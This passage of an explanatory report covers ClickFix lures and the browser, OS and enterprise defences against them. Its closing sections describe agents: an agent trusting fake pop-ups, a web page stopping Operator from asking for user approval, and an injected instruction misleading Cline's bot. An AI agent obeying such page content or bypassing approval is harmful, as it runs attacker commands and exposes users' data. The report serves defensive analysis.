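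Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people and 1,000 copies of an agent each have an average failure rate of 1%. The people fail independently, so any lure catches about ten of them. In an extreme case for the agents, 99 out of 100 lures catch no copies and the last one catches all 1,000, which still averages ten per lure. But an attacker can buy access to the same agent, try all 100 lures in private and publish only the one that works, so the 1% average doesn't protect the agents.

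Real agents fall between these extremes, because the same model can respond differently from one run to the next, and users give it different tasks and permissions. Attackers can test lures on people too, but only in public, where each failed attempt may alert someone. Shared weaknesses also help defenders once they learn of an attack. Once Microsoft had found the route, OpenAI could close it for every Operator user, whereas a company that learns of a new ClickFix page has to warn its employees and hope they remember.

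## Warnings, blocks and isolation in use

Software makers can also protect many people at once by updating a browser or operating system. During 2026 the Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle, Apple, Opera and Google each added a check somewhere between the web page and the shell. None of them appears to have published how many attacks its check stops, so the evidence mostly covers how the checks work, what they miss and how attackers have responded.

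### Checks when the text is copied

Google announced Chrome's ClickFix warning on 20 October 2026. The warning appears only for people who have turned on Enhanced Protection, the stricter setting of Safe Browsing. Safe Browsing is Chrome's system for blocking dangerous sites and downloads. It could already check files downloaded in Chrome, but a ClickFix victim downloads the payload through a terminal or the Run dialog, where Chrome can't check it.

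The Hacker News' *Google Chrome Adds ClickFix Warnings to Stop Users From Running Malicious Commands* (2026) reports that when a user copies text that looks like a suspicious command, Chrome now removes any personal information and sends the rest to Google. If Safe Browsing classifies the command as dangerous, Chrome shows a warning, ideally before the user pastes it.

The check examines the copied text, so a misleading page cannot hide the command from it. *Browser Threat Brief*, by Raza and Vu, describes a fake trading platform that asked visitors to paste what looked like the location of a security certificate. The clipboard held a hidden command, so a visitor could read the page carefully and find nothing wrong.

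Chrome can show the warning to the 1 billion people who use Enhanced Protection (Rijo, 2026, *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*). Other Chrome users have to opt in, and some may not want to. Gangwar (2026), in *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers*, calls Chrome's scam protection better but "more intrusive". The warning also can't help someone who copies a command from a desktop email program, as some recipients of the fake Microsoft security notice from the Iranian group TA450 may have done.

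Google says Enhanced Protection makes people ten times safer from scams than the standard setting. According to *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* (Pogorelec, 2026), that figure compares the average number of safety warnings shown to users of each setting. It doesn't count the attacks that failed, and a false alarm raises it as much as a correct warning. In October, Google also introduced a milder warning for suspicious sites so that it could safely show more warnings. The extra warnings could raise the figure even if users ignored them all.

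Other checks examine the page before a visitor copies a command. Google now uses its Gemini model to check pages for signs of fake antivirus and browser-update scams, and Microsoft's Edge browser warns users who visit a known ClickFix page. These checks can stop a visitor before the instructions appear, but attackers can show a page only to selected visitors, as they did in the campaign CTM360 studied.

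Opera (2026) launched its own defence, Paste Protect, on 2 July, more than three months before Chrome's warning. It is on by default and checks everything a user or website copies for patterns common in malicious commands on Windows, macOS and Linux. If it finds one, it keeps the text off the clipboard and shows a pop-up explaining why. The user can view the first 120 characters of the blocked text.

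Anyone who still wants to copy the text must hold down a button for more than five seconds. People who often copy commands can also choose "Always allow from this site", and Opera suggests GitHub as a site that a developer might trust. Allowing all of GitHub could be risky, because anyone can publish there and attackers have used it to host thousands of malicious projects.

Paste Protect also includes an older feature that warns when another program replaces copied text such as a bank account number. Some of the malware in the early ClearFake campaign did this with cryptocurrency addresses. Opera gives no figures for either part of Paste Protect and says that no system can catch every attack.

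Recognising a malicious command is the hard part, because a fake installation page may differ from the genuine one only in the address inside the command. A filter that looks for suspicious patterns must then block both commands or allow both, unless it has information about the address. Eye Security built a browser extension to detect ClickFix, which at first checked for a few telltale words. Its staff found ways around the extension almost immediately, strengthened it, and then found another. Attackers can test their lures against a browser's filter in the same way.

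### BlockBlock and Apple's warning at the paste

In February 2026, Wardle added a mode to BlockBlock, his free Mac security tool, that asks the user about every paste into a terminal, so the tool doesn't have to recognise bad commands. Once the user has given it permission to observe key presses, BlockBlock checks which program is in front whenever the user presses Command+V, the Mac's paste shortcut. If it is one of five terminal programs, BlockBlock pauses it, displays the clipboard's contents and asks whether to allow the paste. Choosing "Block" empties the clipboard.

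If the text is `echo hello`, the user sees that and can allow it. If a page has secretly replaced the text, the user may notice, so the pause helps against substitution as well as persuasion. Wardle chose not to limit the prompt to text from browsers because some lures arrive by chat or email.

BlockBlock doesn't detect a paste made from the mouse menu. Wardle accepted this limitation because most known lures tell victims to use the keyboard. He also expected people who use terminals every day to tire of approving pastes, so after one approval BlockBlock allows later pastes in the same terminal session without asking again, even if they are malicious.

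*No Paste for You!* (Wardle, 2026) reports that in March BlockBlock caught Infiniti Stealer, which was then new. This shows that the tool can catch malware that it doesn't already know. But BlockBlock also prompts users about harmless pastes, so the harder test is whether a person who believes the lure would choose "Block", and one successful alert doesn't show that.

Apple added a paste warning to Terminal in macOS 26.4, released in the week of 24 March, according to *macOS 26.4 has new Terminal popup warning when pasting commands* (Christoffel, 2026). The alert reads "Possible malware, Paste blocked" and warns that scammers often encourage people to paste text into Terminal. The user can override the block by choosing "Paste Anyway".

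Despite that wording, the warning appears whatever the pasted text is, according to Apple's *Terminal and script protections*, provided that the user hasn't opened Terminal for more than 30 days, the Mac has no common developer tools, and the text came from an app such as a browser, email program or messenger. New Macs also show no warnings for a day so that their owners can set them up. An outside analysis by acodega, *macOS Tahoe 26.4*, counted 74 such apps and found that choosing "Paste Anyway" once turns the warning off permanently.

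These conditions probably explain why some early testers saw no warning. *macOS 26.4 Paste Protection* (2026), a collection of reactions, includes a blogger called Dr. Drang, who pasted a line that sent a download straight to a shell. He saw no warning and asked whether there was "any protection here at all". *Attacks via Terminal*, from heise, also describes a test in which a legitimate command that needed an administrator password triggered no warning. People who write about Terminal tend to use it often, so both testers' Macs were probably exempt.

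People who don't normally use Terminal rarely have a good reason to paste into it, so Apple can warn them with few false alarms. The exemption for regular users is harder to defend because, as heise points out, AI coding tools have brought many beginners to the command line. Someone who starts Claude Code from Terminal every week no longer gets the warning but may be no better at reading a command than before.

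Apple has a separate check that doesn't make this exception. When someone pastes a command into any terminal program, XProtect, the Mac's built-in malware scanner, follows the programs that the command starts. It compares the addresses they contact with a list of known malicious sources and looks for behaviour typical of malware. If it finds either, it can block the activity. This check should catch some commands that developers paste without seeing a warning, though a new address with unfamiliar malware could still get past it.

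*ClickFix-Angriff über Reddit* (Chris, 2026) describes a September attack in which a fake HBO Max advert on Reddit led Mac users to a ClickFix page, and Apple's protection blocked the command. This is direct evidence that the protection can work, but nobody knows how many commands got through.

Wardle found that macOS now creates an event each time someone pastes, and that the event identifies the source app, the destination and the text. This is much better than watching for key presses, but Apple lets only its own software receive the event, so other companies' security tools can't use it.

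### How attackers responded

Within weeks of the macOS update, attackers had a lure that didn't use Terminal. *ClickFix technique uses Script Editor instead of Terminal on macOS* (Xhaflaire, 2026) describes a web page that opened Script Editor, Apple's app for writing and running small automation scripts, to install the infostealer AMOS. Infosecurity Magazine's *Atomic Stealer MacOS ClickFix Attack Bypasses Apple Security Warnings* says the campaign appears to be a direct response to Apple's warning.

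Apple also scans scripts of this kind and blocks those that match known malware, but a newly written script may not match any. In the same collection of reactions as Dr. Drang's test, the Mac writer Howard Oakley called Apple's defences part of a game of "cat and mouse", because macOS has so many other ways to run a script.

If the attackers did move because of the warning, it must have been stopping some people from falling for the lure, or the attackers must have expected it to. Microsoft suspects something similar happened on Windows. Early lures there sent people to a terminal, where a warning about pasting several lines may have deterred some of them, and attackers then switched to the Run dialog. However, Proofpoint had noted a simpler reason for the switch, that the Run dialog takes fewer steps to open. Criminals also change their lures constantly, so a move soon after a new warning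 is only moderate evidence that the warning worked.

When attackers move to a new route, the change can help defenders a little because each new route needs new instructions. In the Script Editor campaign, the browser also showed a prompt asking whether to let the website open the app, which gave victims who had never heard of Script Editor another chance to stop.

### Blocking the command

Companies can remove the Run dialog altogether. *The Return of the Albanian Computer Virus* (DAK, 2026) describes how a Windows administrator can do this by changing one setting in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's computers. The setting also removes the "New Task" command from Task Manager and stops people from opening network folders and local drives by typing their location in Internet Explorer. The change is harder for companies that manage accounts only through Microsoft's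 cloud service, because they need a script instead.

When the Run dialog is blocked, an employee who follows a lure and presses Windows+R finds that nothing opens. Unlike a warning, the block doesn't depend on a deceived person making a good decision. But text/plain points out that the block leaves Command Prompt, PowerShell and other terminals available, so it wouldn't stop a TerminalFix page, which sends people to one of these.

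Blocking the Windows Run dialog affects some people more than others. Capstone Technologies Group's *Huntress Managed ESPM Attack Reduction Disrupts ClickFix PowerShell Abuse* describes a Huntress service that blocks Windows+R only for people who never use it. They lose almost nothing, and they may also be the least likely to realise that a robot check should not need that shortcut. There appears to be no public count of infections before and after a company made either change.

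Microsoft suggests a narrower rule that lets people keep the Run dialog but stops it from starting programs such as PowerShell. It also recommends PowerShell's execution policies, which can require scripts to carry a trusted signature. Ebi Study's *「私はロボットではありません」でWindows+Rを押せと出たら偽物*, a Japanese guide to fake robot checks, says that the execution policy won't stop a ClickFix attack. This is true of the pasted command, because the policy applies to script files and not to commands entered directly. The policy may still help if the command saves a script to disk and tries to run it.

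Once the command starts, endpoint detection software can respond. It records what programs do on a computer and stops activity that looks malicious. On an office computer, an unusual PowerShell command from the Run dialog is a good clue that an attack is under way. Microsoft also scans scripts as they run, which helps when the pasted text is unreadable.

In early 2025, Microsoft's analysts saw thousands of devices a month on which a user had run a ClickFix command even though endpoint detection was on. This is one of the few figures available for this stage. Endpoint detection can act only after a command has started, so it did not keep these users from running the commands, but it may have stopped many of the attacks before any theft.

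The analysts collected commands from Windows' history of Run dialog entries, extracted the attackers' addresses and blocked them on other customers' computers. A command that can't reach its server can't fetch the payload. But this method finds an address only after somebody has run the command, and Microsoft gives no figure for how far infections fell. Sellers of ClickFix kits advertise that their commands get past antivirus software, which gives them a reason to keep changing addresses and disguises.

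### Limiting what a stolen session can do

If the malware runs, the next defence is to make the data it steals less useful. An infostealer often takes session cookies, small pieces of data that a browser sends to a website to show that its user has already logged in. An attacker who copies a valid cookie may be able to enter the account without a password or a second login step.

This is why Ebi Study says changing passwords is not enough after someone has pressed Enter. It also recommends disconnecting the computer, signing out of every session and running an offline malware scan. If the person stopped before pressing Enter, closing the window is enough. Signing out everywhere makes the old cookies useless, but it has to happen before the attacker uses them. In the infection Field Effect investigated, the malware uploaded its stolen data in under two minutes.

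Websites can reduce that rush by ending sessions sooner or asking for another login before a payment or a change of password. They can also tie a session to a secret key stored in the computer's security hardware, so a copied cookie won't work on another machine. The key doesn't help much if the attacker controls the victim's computer, because the attacker can use the session there.

The ConsentFix attack avoids most of these defences because the victim pastes a web address, which contains no command for a filter to detect. Push Security adds that a victim who is already logged in may not have to enter a password or pass another check, so even a passkey, a login method that resists ordinary phishing, doesn't protect the account.

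### Whether people heed the warnings

An attacker can prepare users for almost any warning. The lure page could tell them that macOS will show a routine security message and that they should choose "Paste Anyway". The warning in Chrome's developer console has the same weakness, since the attacker can explain it on the web page before the user sees it.

People also learn to ignore frequent warnings. Text/plain gives 99.99% as a rough guess, not a measurement, of the share of pastes that are harmless. At that rate, one paste in 10,000 would be dangerous. A developer who pastes 20 commands on each of 250 working days makes 5,000 pastes a year. If every paste triggered a warning, the developer would on average dismiss about two years of pointless warnings for each useful one.

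A warning can still be worthwhile even though some people will continue past it. ClickFix works by keeping victims moving through short, familiar steps, and a delay interrupts them. Opera's five-second hold gives them time to question the robot check. Apple's message also describes the scam, so the attacker has to persuade victims to disbelieve a direct warning from their computer. People who had never heard of ClickFix may then recognise the attack.

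The closest measurement of such an obstacle comes from Cao and colleagues' survey about address-bar scripts, in which having to type the first part of a script roughly halved the share of people willing to run it. Respondents were answering about imagined messages, and the obstacle was not a warning, so the result can't be used to estimate how often Apple's or Opera's design works. It does suggest that even a small extra step can put off a large share of people.

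Apple, Google and Opera could measure this more directly by recording how many people continue after a warning and how many of the commands they then run are malicious. They could also randomly assign users to a warning with a delay or one with a clearer message to see which works better.

### Which defences protect an agent

Many of these defences watch for copying, pasting or opening the Run dialog. An agent that controls a desktop by mouse and keyboard may do all of these, but one with direct access to a shell can run commands without them.

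| Defence | Agent using a desktop | Agent calling a shell directly |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's or Opera's check on copied text | Can apply if the agent copies in that browser | Does not apply |
| BlockBlock's or Apple's paste warning | Can apply, but the agent may dismiss it | Does not apply |
| Removing the Run dialog | Blocks that route | Has no effect |
| Endpoint detection | Applies | Applies, but normal work can look suspicious |
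| Isolation and limits on network access | Apply | Apply |

If a warning appears on the agent's screen, the model has to interpret it like any other text. The agent might stop, or it might treat the warning as an obstacle to finishing the task. In Ding and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always trusted the fake pop-ups. A five-second hold might make a person reconsider, but it is unlikely to have that effect on an agent. Nobody appears to have tested how agents respond to BlockBlock, Paste Protect or Apple's warning.

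Agent products have their own version of the paste warning, an approval prompt that shows the user a command and waits for permission to run it. This can stop an attack if the user recognises that the command is unrelated to what they asked the agent to do. However, the user may not have seen the page the command came from, and Aikido found that many people approve these prompts without checking them.

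Microsoft's researchers showed with Operator that a web page can stop a model from asking for the user's approval. The software that runs the commands therefore has to require that approval itself, so that a page can't remove the requirement by manipulating the model.

An approval prompt would be more useful if it showed where the command came from. The agent's software can record which page the agent has just read, information that a shell cannot get from a pasted line. The prompt could then show that a command came from an unfamiliar website and will download a program from another. The software could require approval only for commands like this and let routine ones run, which would avoid some of the repetition that makes people stop reading the prompts.

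Isolation limits the damage even if the lure deceives both the agent and its user. For example, if an agent runs an infostealer in a container that holds one software project and none of the user's browser data, the malware finds no saved passwords or cryptocurrency wallets.

Allowing the container to contact only approved addresses adds another barrier. A command from a fake installation page then probably can't download its payload, and malware that gets in another way has difficulty sending data out. But the approved list must include the services that developers install packages from, and attackers can publish there too, as the researchers in the llms.txt test did.

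Some secrets also don't need to be within the agent's reach. Cline's bot only had to sort problem reports, which doesn't require permission to publish software. If the publishing token had been out of reach, the attacker's instruction could still have misled the bot but could not have led to a tampered release.

Isolation is less practical when the user wants the agent to change the computer it runs on. Many people find OpenClaw useful because it can reach their files, browser and accounts, and a container that blocked this access would also remove much of what it can do. The agent's work also has to leave the container eventually. If the agent adds malicious code to a project and the developer later runs that project on an ordinary laptop, the attack continues there.

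No public test appears to give the same agent the same fake installation pages with and without these limits. Such a test would need to count the passwords and files an attacker could reach as well as the commands the agent ran, because an isolated agent can be fooled just as often but expose much less.
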